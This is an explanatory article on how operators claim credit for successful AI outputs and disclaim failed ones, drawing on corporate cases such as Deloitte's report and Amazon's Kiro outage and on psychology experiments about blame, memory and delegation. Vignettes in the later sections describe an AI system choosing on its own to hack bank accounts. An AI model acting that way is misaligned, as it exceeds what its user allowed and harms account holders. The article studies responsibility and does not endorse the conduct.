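# Claiming credit and shifting blame for AI outputs

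## What does it mean to claim or disclaim an AI output?

People and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write reports, draft court filings, make images and change computer code. Humans still get most of the praise and blame for the results, and how much a person gets depends partly on how they describe their share of the work. They may describe it differently when an output succeeds than when it fails. Psychologists study how often this happens, philosophers disagree about when it is fair, and patent, copyright and liability law each give people reasons to describe their share in a particular way.

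Suppose a consultant types a two-line request into an AI system to produce a market report for one client, then does the same for another. The consultant skims each report for ten minutes and sends it out under the firm's name. The first report wins the firm a contract, but the second contains a false figure for the size of a market, and the client who relied on it loses money.

When a partner at the firm praises the first report, the consultant may reply, "I knew what this client needed, so I framed the question around that and checked the result." When the second client complains, the consultant may say, "The AI made up the number. I only passed on what it gave me." Both replies are partly true, since the consultant did choose the question and read the report, and the system did produce the number. But the consultant did the same work both times, and the partner and the client each hear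 only one reply.

The example is invented but plausible. In August 2026, AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, counted four major scandals in a year over reports from the Big Four accounting and consulting firms.

### Operators, claims and disclaimers

An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and puts its output to use. Several parties can fit that description at once. The consultant is the user. The consulting firm is the deploying organisation: it pays for the system, sets the rules for checking and puts its name on the report. The company that built the system is the developer, and it becomes an operator itself when it runs the system for its own purposes. (The European Union's AI Act has a different usage. Its definition of "operator", in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, takes in manufacturers, importers and distributors as well as providers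 and deployers, while RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, leaves "users" off the list of actors altogether.)

It matters who is assigning responsibility. In 2026 the detection company GPTZero examined a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. KPMG withdrew the report, said it was reviewing what had happened, and said it expects its people to follow its AI guidelines, including human checks of content and sources. This account comes from the organisation that deployed the AI, and it suggests the users were responsible. A user might answer that the firm supplied the tool and set the deadline.

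An operator's *account of involvement* is what they say they and the system each did to produce an output. Operators *claim* an output when they present it as their own work or the result of their own decisions. They *disclaim* it when they present it as the machine's doing and not their own.

The phrase "or as the result of one's own decisions" is included because who typed the words is a poor test of whose work something is. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person can write every sentence of a text whose central angle came from the system, or have the system write most of it to a plan the person had already formed. Some claims of credit rest on decisions alone. MIT Sloan describes an AI-generated portrait that sold for $432,500 after an initial estimate of $10,000. The art collective that had selected, printed, marketed and sold the image received all the money,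 although machine-learning researchers and others had contributed to the portrait.

Ye's own test is whether somebody understands the judgments in a piece of work, can defend them and will take responsibility for correcting them. Where nobody can, Ye calls the result "unowned judgment". The consultant would do badly on this test with both reports. If the first client asked why the report ranks one market above another, the consultant could not explain it after a ten-minute skim. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) calls this "procedural ownership", where the worker prompted the AI, then reviewed and accepted its output, but is not enough of an author to defend the work when questioned.

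An operator can also claim an output by keeping quiet. A client who receives a report under a consulting firm's name will tend to assume that a consultant did the analysis. People often keep quiet to protect themselves. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to discuss it, because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigour. The worry has some basis. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) combined 375 coworker responses to a two-wave survey with a scenario experiment. Coworkers who saw a colleague as working more with AI gave that colleague less help, and suspicions that the colleague was lazy or dodging responsibility explained part of the link.

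According to the same study, a person's account of their involvement carries so much weight because coworkers can see the output, and often that someone used AI, but not the prompting, filtering and checking behind it. The page can be identical whether someone skimmed it for ten minutes or spent three hours verifying it.

With a good or a bad output, and the human or the machine getting the credit, there are four possible accounts:

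| | The account credits the human | The account credits the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The report wins a contract** | "My analysis won it." The consultant claims credit. | "The system did nearly all of it." The consultant disclaims credit. |
| **The report costs a client money** | "I sent it without checking the figure." The consultant accepts blame. | "The AI made up the figure." The consultant disclaims blame. |

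Each of these accounts could be fair in some case. The problem is switching columns between the two rows when the work was the same. The example holds effort fixed because different accounts would be correct if the consultant had spent three hours rebuilding the first report and ten minutes on the second.

Describing one's involvement the same way in both cases also does not commit anyone to assigning equal credit and blame. The consultant could say of both reports, "I typed two lines and skimmed the result," and a listener might reasonably think that this earns no praise for the first and a good deal of blame for the second.

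### Cause, moral desert and legal position

"Who is responsible for the false figure?" can be a question about causes, about who deserves blame, or about the law. People often disclaim an AI output by answering only the question about causes, as if that also settled the questions of blame and law.

*Causal* attribution identifies who or what brought about the output. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is a cause of the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her for them. If she drops the tube on purpose, she both causes the deaths and is to blame for them. The false figure has several causes. The system generated it, the consultant asked for the report and sent it, and the firm supplied the system. "The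 AI made up the number" is a true statement about causes, but the consultant is still one of them.

*Moral* attribution asks who deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists the usual conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, adds that ignorance is no excuse when the person should have known. The consultant seems to meet all these conditions for the false figure. Nobody forced the consultant to send the report after ten minutes, and after a year of public scandals over invented references, a consultant can hardly claim that such errors were unforeseeable.

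The AI system does not meet the conditions. Goetze argues that current systems have no intentions and no sensitivity to moral reasons, so blaming one is "merely shouting into the void". Some philosophers think that when systems are more autonomous, the humans don't meet the conditions either, which would leave a "responsibility gap" where nobody can fairly be blamed. The example is probably not such a gap, since the user had the report and could have checked it.

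*Legal* attribution determines who holds which rights and duties. In copyright law, authorship is the status of having created a work's expression, and in the United States only a human can have it. In patent law, inventorship belongs to the people who conceived the invention. Liability is the duty to bear the legal consequences of a harm, usually by paying damages. Someone can have one of these without the others. The consultant might hold no copyright in the second report, because the system wrote it, and still owe the client money for its contents. Legal attribution can also differ from moral attribution. A firm may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even though its managers did nothing wrong.

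The law also limits what disclaiming can achieve. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that AI systems lack legal personality under current law and cannot bear liability. Saying "the AI did it" can therefore at most shift liability to another person or company, or leave the client with the loss. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, apply a body of law to each party: product liability to designers and developers, negligence and the duty of care to deploying institutions, and contributory negligence to users whose own carelessness added to the harm.

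### What a changing account costs an investigator

An employer, regulator or investigator who looks into the false figure wants to know which decision to change. The consultant may have skipped a check that the firm requires, the firm's deadlines may leave only ten minutes for checking, or the system may invent figures so often that nobody should use it for market data. Each problem needs a different fix, and the investigator relies heavily on the operators' accounts to tell which problems occurred.

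Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare compliance system shows how hard this gets. The country's employment department hired Deloitte for the review in December 2024. The July 2025 report cited academic works that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Over the next few months Deloitte explained the errors several times, to different readers.

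- In August, by the later account of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte staff apologised and put the problem down to poorly transcribed citations and references.
- On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that generative AI tools had produced inaccurate outputs. Its team had used them to shorten a case summary and to complete and format citations. The whole team had training in responsible use, Deloitte added, and a review had caught some errors and missed others.
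- On 26 September, in a letter to the employment department about the corrected report, Deloitte mentioned only the "agreed use" of an AI tool in the technical part of the review. The department had approved that tool for analysing computer code. The citation work had used other tools.
- On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised through its chief executive, who took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" and did not mention AI.

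Some of this can be reconciled, since a review can take place and still fall short of the firm's own process. Deloitte had also told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that the employment department objected that nobody had told it about AI, and that Deloitte withdrew the statement on 12 September, saying it had "previously understood" otherwise. The statement may well have been an honest mistake, but an official trying to prevent a repeat would have looked at transcription in August, at the AI tools and the limits of review in early September, and at supervision in October.

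Deloitte also distinguished the report's findings and recommendations, which it stood by throughout, from the references, which it corrected. AI had also helped to analyse the computer code, but the corrections Deloitte listed on 26 September concerned only the citations, the case summary, and grammar and structure. The distinction is accurate if nothing else was wrong. Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the errors, doubted it. HCAMag quotes him as saying that the new version replaced single fake references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on particular evidence. Without a record of how the team reached its findings, an outsider cannot tell whether Rudge or Deloitte is right.

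Responsibility for shared work was hard to assign long before AI. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. An AI system gives everyone in such a chain one more thing to blame, and unlike a colleague, it can't contradict them from memory or to protect its own interests. Killoran and Park warn that when the algorithm gets the blame, the engineers, executives and institutions behind it escape scrutiny, "and nothing changes".

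### When the shift runs the other way

The consultant gains by claiming the good report and disclaiming the bad one. The system's developer would gain by crediting the system with the report that won the contract and blaming the bad one on a consultant who carelessly failed to check a figure. Goetze sees a similar temptation for computing professionals, who may "accept the praise while deflecting" calls to put right the harm their systems do.

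Amazon has such an interest because it both makes and uses AI coding tools. After press reports that its coding tool Kiro had caused an outage in December 2025, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

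That may be entirely correct about the cause, because somebody did set those permissions, but "user" is a narrow word. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The new rule is consistent with Amazon's point that the same thing could have happened with any tool, but it also suggests that part of the fault lay with the deploying organisation's own rules.

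A company can also protect itself in court by insisting that humans made the decision. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that physicians had approved. Killoran and Park report that UnitedHealth maintains the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Which side is right depends on what the reviewers did with the algorithm's recommendations. People who work with such systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without checking it enough.

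## Do people credit themselves and blame the machine?

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame something else for failures. The consultant who takes credit for the good report and blames the AI for the bad one fits that description. Psychologists have found the bias many times in people who work alone or with other people, but the evidence from people who work with AI is more mixed. In several experiments, people took more of the blame when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague.

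Some of the disagreement comes from researchers testing for the bias in different ways. One experiment may compare how people explain success and failure. Another may look only at failures and compare how harshly people judge themselves and others who did the same thing. A third may replace a human partner with an AI and measure how the blame shifts. The same person can look self-serving on one of these comparisons and not on the others.

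### Explaining success and failure

Researchers asked this question about computers long before chatbots. In *Are Computers Scapegoats* (Moon and Nass, 1998), 80 people worked with a computer on a task that turned out well or badly. They blamed the computer less for failure and credited it more for success when its personality resembled their own. People who had more control over the outcome attributed it more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. In *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction*, 63 people learned a physical movement from a robot, which then rated their performance. They took credit for good ratings and blamed the robot for bad ones.

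A larger experiment with students seemed to show that a machine partner removes the bias. According to *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), a press release from the University of Portsmouth, 426 students took a quiz and got feedback on how their team had done. Those with a human partner gave good feedback more weight than bad, while those with a "virtual robot" partner weighed both about equally and judged their own ability more accurately. Zahra Murad, one of the researchers, concluded that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool.

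That conclusion probably goes too far. The abstract of *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) describes the teammate's replacement as a "random fundamental", meaning a factor set by chance, which doesn't give advice or write reports as an AI system can. The students with human partners weren't scapegoating them either, since they overrated their partners as well as themselves. People also sometimes blame chance. In *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill*, participants did a movement task in which rewards depended on either skill or luck, and they attributed their successes to skill and their failures to luck.

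*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) comes closer to the consultant's situation, because the AI and its errors were real. Ren gave 342 Chinese undergraduates a set of reasoning problems, which each student first answered alone. Two of the three groups then consulted ChatGPT before giving a final answer, and one of those two also got a short prompt to reflect on the advice. Afterwards the students learned whether they had been right and rated the causes of their result. On an index of self-serving attribution, the group that only consulted ChatGPT scored 0.42, and the group that also got the reflection prompt scored 0.21.

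So students with a real AI adviser did explain their right and wrong answers differently. The index combines blame for ChatGPT with blame for the task's difficulty, so it is harder to tell how much of this was blame for the AI. Some of the blame was also fair. Students with plain access followed ChatGPT's wrong recommendations 62.4% of the time, and those who did were right to say that the advice misled them. Taking the credit when the advice was right is more doubtful. Ren's students also had little at stake, since their course credit did not depend on their accuracy.

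Du, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, found that 466 participants held mainly themselves accountable for both successes and failures in work with generative AI, while sharing some of the accountability with others. This is compatible with a self-serving bias, since someone who took 80% of the credit and 65% of the blame would still hold mainly themselves accountable for both. But it suggests that users don't typically keep the credit and shift the blame to the AI.

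The bias between two humans isn't huge either. In the human data from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of players divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for getting caught. The share of credit people claimed was 0.081 higher than the share of blame, or about eight percentage points if the shares run from 0 to 1. AI agents in the same game showed the same bias, but it was less than half as large (0.031).

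### Judging one's own AI-assisted choices and other people's

The best-known evidence that people use AI as an excuse comes from Dong and Bocian's *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (2024), which describes three preregistered experiments with 1,259 participants in total. In all three, participants read and judged vignettes, or short stories.

In Study 1, 391 Americans imagined that they, or someone called Alex, owned a self-driving Tesla. In one story, the owner chose an "Assertive" driving profile and the car hit a pedestrian. In the other, the owner chose a "Chill" profile and the car stopped in time. Participants rated the owner from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, a lot of praise). They gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0 for the accident, and themselves 16.3 and Alex 14.6 for the avoided accident.

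These gaps are small. Participants also rated the car as a little more aware and capable when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7). Dong and Bocian treat this as a sign that people shift responsibility to the AI when they judge themselves. That sign seems weak, because people may think better of a car they imagine owning, and Dong and Bocian accept that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

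Study 2 is more informative. Its 587 participants read about a game in which one player divides $10 with a stranger. The player, who was either the participant or someone called Riley, first consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts. In the selfish version, the player kept $8 and gave away $2. Each participant judged the choice twice, once after Delphi had labelled an $8/$2 split ethical and once after it had labelled the split unethical.

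| Delphi's verdict on the $8/$2 split | Rating of one's own selfish choice | Rating of Riley's selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When Delphi approved of the split, people judged themselves about nine points less harshly than they judged Riley. When it condemned the split, they judged themselves about five points more harshly. So the AI's advice can either give people an excuse or take one away. Dong and Bocian suggest that people find it harder to justify a doubtful choice to themselves just after being reminded of the moral rule.

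Blame-shifting explains only part of this pattern. Delphi's approval raised people's ratings of themselves by 6.6 points, which is consistent with shifting some of the responsibility to the AI. But it also lowered their ratings of Riley by 7.9 points. If the AI's approval worked as an excuse, it should have raised Riley's ratings too. Participants may have accepted the excuse for themselves but seen Riley as using the AI to avoid responsibility, though the experiment didn't test this.

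Other participants in Study 2 judged a fair $5/$5 split and rated themselves above Riley whether or not the split agreed with Delphi's advice. Dong and Bocian conclude that people share blame with the AI but not credit, which is very close to what the consultant did. But this is an inference, because participants judged the human and were never asked how responsible Delphi was. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, and a friend who said "$8 is fine" might provide just as good an excuse.

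Study 3 examined how people judge members of their own group instead of themselves. Its 281 participants judged a man or a woman who made the selfish choice. When Delphi had approved the choice, they rated people of their own gender at −0.5 and people of the other gender at −7.6. When the story had no AI in it, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6. The gap between own-gender and other-gender ratings differed significantly between the two conditions (p = .03). The p-values for the paper's follow-up tests appear to be swapped, since the seven-point gap is listed with p = .39 and the one-point gap with p = .01. The means and the overall test are safer to rely on. They suggest that people accepted the AI as an excuse mainly for their own gender, although ratings of the other gender stayed about the same instead of falling as Riley's had.

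### Sharing a mistake with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that processed loan applications and made a mistake. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake.

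Participants then divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the human in question and 50 split it evenly. In every experiment, they assigned more responsibility to that human when the teammate was an AI.

| Study and mistake | Who the participant judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
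| 2: falsified finances | Someone else | 65.6* | 51.4 | 14.2* |
| 2: filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: unaffordable loans | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

*The paper also prints this mean as 64.6, which would make the difference 13.2.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to act and decide. People see the AI as following instructions and the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In Study 2, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI teammate raised the human's responsibility. Two other explanations had less support. Study 3 found no sign that people took the blame because AI threatened their sense of worth. In Study 4, people thought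 the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't explain how they divided the responsibility.

The slider probably adds to the effect. It makes participants divide responsibility between two parties, so anyone who thinks a machine can't be responsible has to assign all of it to the human. They can't assign any to the bank that designed the process or the company that sold the software. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't preregister the studies, although the effect appeared in all four.

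Study 4 shows how these results fit with Dong and Bocian's. Half of its 601 participants imagined being the bank employee, and half read about an employee called Jo. With an AI teammate, participants put 55.6 points on themselves and 64.1 on Jo, a gap of 8.5. With a human teammate, they put 45.3 on themselves and 55.1 on Jo, a gap of 9.8. People went easier on themselves than on Jo by about the same amount with either teammate, but they put nine or ten points more on both themselves and Jo when the teammate was an AI.

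The two papers therefore make different comparisons. Dong and Bocian find that people are more lenient towards themselves than towards another person. Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compare an AI partner with a human one, and find that people are readier to take the blame when the partner is an AI. Someone in the bank employee's position can take more blame than they would alongside a human colleague and still take less than they would assign to Jo. Nyilasy and colleagues write that their effect "trumps" self-serving bias, but judging by their numbers, the bias probably remained at nearly full size and the AI effect was added to it.

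The stories also differed in that Delphi gave a clear verdict the player could point to, while at the bank nobody knew whether the human or the AI had caused the problem. This may matter for real operators, because one who can show a specific AI recommendation has a much better excuse than one who knows only that the team got something wrong.

### How outsiders divide the responsibility

Operators usually explain their part in an AI output to someone, such as a client, a manager or a regulator. That audience's beliefs about AI affect how much an operator can gain by disclaiming the output.

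Observers seem to hold a person less responsible when the AI did more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a bad legal recommendation. When the AI only searched and organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. The rating was 4.44 when the AI drafted the recommendation and the human could change it, and 3.87 when the AI did most of the analysis and the human checked for obvious procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The drop in the reviewer's rating may be reasonable, since the reviewer had less authority in the later versions, but it also gives a reviewer who is in trouble a reason to understate their role.

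How much people blame the user or the AI depends a lot on who chose the harmful step. In the vignettes used in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal.

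Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hack and a human carried it out. The human got 87 points for obeying, compared with 47 for the AI when it had obeyed. This agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues' view that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

Adding other parties to the story also changed how much participants blamed the user. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests, blame for the user fell and blame for the AI hardly moved. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the means, the user's blame then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. Nyilasy and colleagues' two-party slider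 may therefore overstate how much blame a human would get in a real case, where people could also blame the employer and the vendor.

How people see the AI also affects whom they blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, begins with a case from Stanford Medical Center in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians got a place in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Joo asked whether people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind, and whether they then blame the humans less.

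The answer to the first question was yes in all three of Joo's studies. In the two experiments, Joo gave the AI a name and hobbies, and people blamed it more. The second answer depended on how Joo measured blame. When participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, blame for the company fell as blame for the AI rose. When they rated each party separately, it didn't fall. The final experiment had only 101 participants, and its results were just significant on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass. The AI also got less blame than the humans throughout. (In a Boston Consulting Group experiment on a named AI "employee", Fortune (2026) reports that reviewers blamed the AI more and themselves less, but Success reports small differences across the full sample.)

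These studies all concern harm, and outsiders may treat successes differently. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people judge a driver whose car had an AI warning system. On a 200-point scale, participants rated the active AI's responsibility 86 points higher when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed, while their rating of the driver changed by only 3 points. They held the driver and the AI about equally responsible for avoiding the crash.

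These outsiders credited the machine more than they blamed it, the reverse of what the consultant did. They had no successes of their own to protect, and the pattern is sensible because a system that warns a driver who then crashes anyway has done its job. Longin and colleagues tested the crash and the avoided crash on separately recruited groups, so differences between the groups could account for some of the 86 points. Still, the result is encouraging for a developer who wants credit for a system's successes, and less so for a user who hopes an audience will blame the system for a failure.

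A follow-up with 194 people looked at crashes in cars with a non-AI warning system. Whether that system was active made no significant difference to how responsible people held the driver. In the original study, an active AI system lowered the driver's responsibility rating after a crash by 28 points, even though people described both systems as tools. The word "AI" may by itself reduce how responsible people hold the driver.

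### From vignettes to real mistakes

Most people accept the blame when they talk about their own work with AI. In *My Fault, Not the Machine's*, Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray (2025) surveyed 630 users of generative AI, and 66.4% said they are primarily at fault for errors, though answers varied by occupation. Users also said they often evaluate the output critically and rarely accept it unchanged.

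This is stronger evidence of what people think the right answer is than of what they will say to an angry client. People lose nothing by accepting blame for errors in general, and most would rather describe themselves as careful. Ren's students, whose behaviour was recorded, accepted most of the wrong advice ChatGPT gave them.

The vignette experiments have a similar weakness, because participants only imagined a car accident or an unfair loan, and nobody's job or savings depended on their answers. Dong and Bocian point to earlier research in which responses to stories and actual behaviour showed consistent patterns of self-interest, and they expect the bias to grow when people have something real at stake. That seems plausible, but the bias could also shrink in a workplace where the boss can check the records. Nyilasy and colleagues note that they measured only stated responsibility, not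 whether people would report the error, apologise or compensate anyone. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers also decided that an AI would be involved, while real operators often choose to delegate to one.

Many participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most of those lived in the United States or Britain. Few were judging a mistake in their own profession. The experiments also used AI in very different roles, from a moral adviser to a warning light. An agent that works for a day without supervision may seem much more autonomous to its user than the loan software did. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right about autonomy, that user should feel less responsible.

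To settle this question, an experiment would need to pay people for good results, let a real AI system cause some of the errors, and compare the AI with a human partner. Existing experiments have only some of these features. *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* offered rewards but did not use AI, and Ren's experiment included real AI errors but did not pay participants for accuracy.

The evidence so far suggests that people don't generally shift the blame for their failures to the machine. On average, they seem to keep the larger share of it, and more than they would with a human colleague. They also tend to judge themselves somewhat less harshly than they judge another person in the same position, by roughly three to nine points out of 100 in the experiments with AI. There is less evidence that people credit themselves more for success than they blame themselves for failure, and it comes largely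 from Ren's study of students and Dong and Bocian's Study 2, which compared a selfish choice with a fair one.

An AI is easiest to blame when it recommended the thing that went wrong or chose the harmful step by itself, and hard to blame when it gave a warning. If the consultant's system had presented the false figure as fact, the consultant would readily say "the AI made up the number," and many clients might partly accept that. The consultant would probably find the excuse harder to believe if the system had marked the figure as unverified.

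## Is the shifting deliberate or an honest mistake?

Suppose the consultant tells the partner, "The angle of that report was mine," when the AI system suggested it. The partner can't tell from that sentence alone whether the consultant is mistaken or lying. The consultant may have forgotten where the angle came from. They may remember the exchange but sincerely overrate what their two-line request contributed. Or they may know the truth and claim credit anyway because the partner decides promotions.

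These causes should leave different traces. Forgetting gets worse with time, and it should make people lose credit they deserve as well as gain credit they don't. Sincere misjudgment should appear right after the work, in private, and even when people are paid to answer accurately. A strategic account should change with the audience and the reward. Strategy can also show up before the work begins, if people give up time or money to involve an AI in a task they could easily do without it, a choice that misremembering the work can't explain.

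### Forgetting who did what

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember what they did with an AI. Their 184 participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they took a memory test that few had expected. They saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had used the chatbot to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

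| How they got the idea | How they wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues also express these results as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When participants produced both the idea and the sentence alone, their odds of being right about the idea were about 12 to 1. The odds were 95% lower, about 0.6 to 1, when the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence.

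A score of 37.7% is worse than chance. Participants mostly mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own once they had written about them. Zindulka and colleagues favour the explanation that people don't store the source of a thought but infer it from other things they remember, such as the effort of producing it. An idea of one to three keywords leaves few such clues, and having written the sentence may also make the idea feel like their own.

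The design of the test may have added to the problem in mixed work, because participants saw the sentence again but not the idea. Anyone who assumed that the idea and the sentence had the same source would do well when they had worked alone or used the chatbot throughout, and badly when they had mixed the two. The table shows this pattern, so the 79.3% for all-chatbot work may overstate how well people remembered. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that participants truly recalled the source of an idea for only 39% of the items they recognised, compared with 62% for sentences.

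People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right about whose idea it was. For chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. If the consultant sounds sure that the angle was theirs, the partner still can't tell much about whether it was.

When participants had to guess, they leaned towards claiming ideas and towards attributing sentences to the chatbot. A consultant with the same habits would honestly say, "The idea was mine, but the AI wrote it up." That would bring the consultant credit if the partner likes the idea, and shift blame to the AI if the client finds a false figure in the text. But nobody praised or blamed the participants for their ideas, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's memories shift with the outcome. Forgetting alone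 can't explain why someone would claim a good report and disclaim a bad one, but people who forget who contributed what can settle on the version that flatters them. They may have less to guess about in an office, where they can often look up their old chats, which the participants couldn't do.

### Sincerely misjudging one's own part

A person can remember every prompt they wrote and still be wrong about how much they contributed. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue that people who use large language models (LLMs) mistake the quality of the output for their own ability. For example, someone who gets a working program from an LLM may conclude that they can program.

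Kim and colleagues give several reasons why this might happen. Prompts and replies build on each other, so it is hard to say where the user's contribution ends. LLMs write fluently, and people take fluency as a sign of skill. Users do less of the thinking, so they have less evidence of what they could do alone. They also don't see the steps between their request and the result.

Kim and colleagues support their argument with examples from programming, hiring and education, which they describe as patterns rather than controlled tests. They list the experiments that researchers still need to do, such as comparing how competent people feel with and without an LLM, measuring how well they perform, and varying how visible the LLM's help is. They also used LLMs to help draft the paper, and they state that the human author made all the theoretical claims and final decisions. That may well be true,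 but if their theory is right, anyone would find that hard to judge about their own work.

The theory also explains only half of what the consultant did. Kim and colleagues say that the error doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. A consultant who sincerely confuses the system's work with their own should therefore feel that the false figure was their mistake too. This confusion can explain why someone claims one report and disclaims the other only if it changes with what is convenient for them.

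In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found signs that people's beliefs about AI bend in this way. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants, who could either choose between two charity donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children, or delegate the choice and never learn the result. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant. In the larger experiment, 27.8% delegated when they could use an AI, compared with 18.3% when the delegate was human.

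For some participants the donation was real, and for others it was imaginary. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. People seem to have thought better of the AI when it could make a real decision for them. Hüholt and Szech assigned people to the groups at random, so earlier opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the difference, though it is only 0.18 points.

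The reasons participants gave in the smaller experiment fit the same explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People who delegate to an AI have a more respectable reason for avoiding a hard choice, and they may well believe it. The consultant can be sincere in later saying "I trusted the system," even if that trust was convenient.

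Hüholt and Szech compare this to "moral wiggle room", which they take from a 2007 paper by Dana and colleagues. The term refers to features of a situation that let people behave selfishly without looking selfish to others or to themselves. The trial registration *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* describes the usual experiment, in which a player can choose whether to find out, for free, what each option would pay. A player who doesn't look can take the better-paid option and truthfully say they didn't know it would hurt anyone.

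The consultant's ten-minute skim could work the same way. If the consultant skipped a proper check because they suspected it would turn up problems, "I didn't know the figure was false" would still be true. The decision not to look would be dishonest, but an investigator who only asked whether the statement was true would miss that.

### Giving up time to involve an AI

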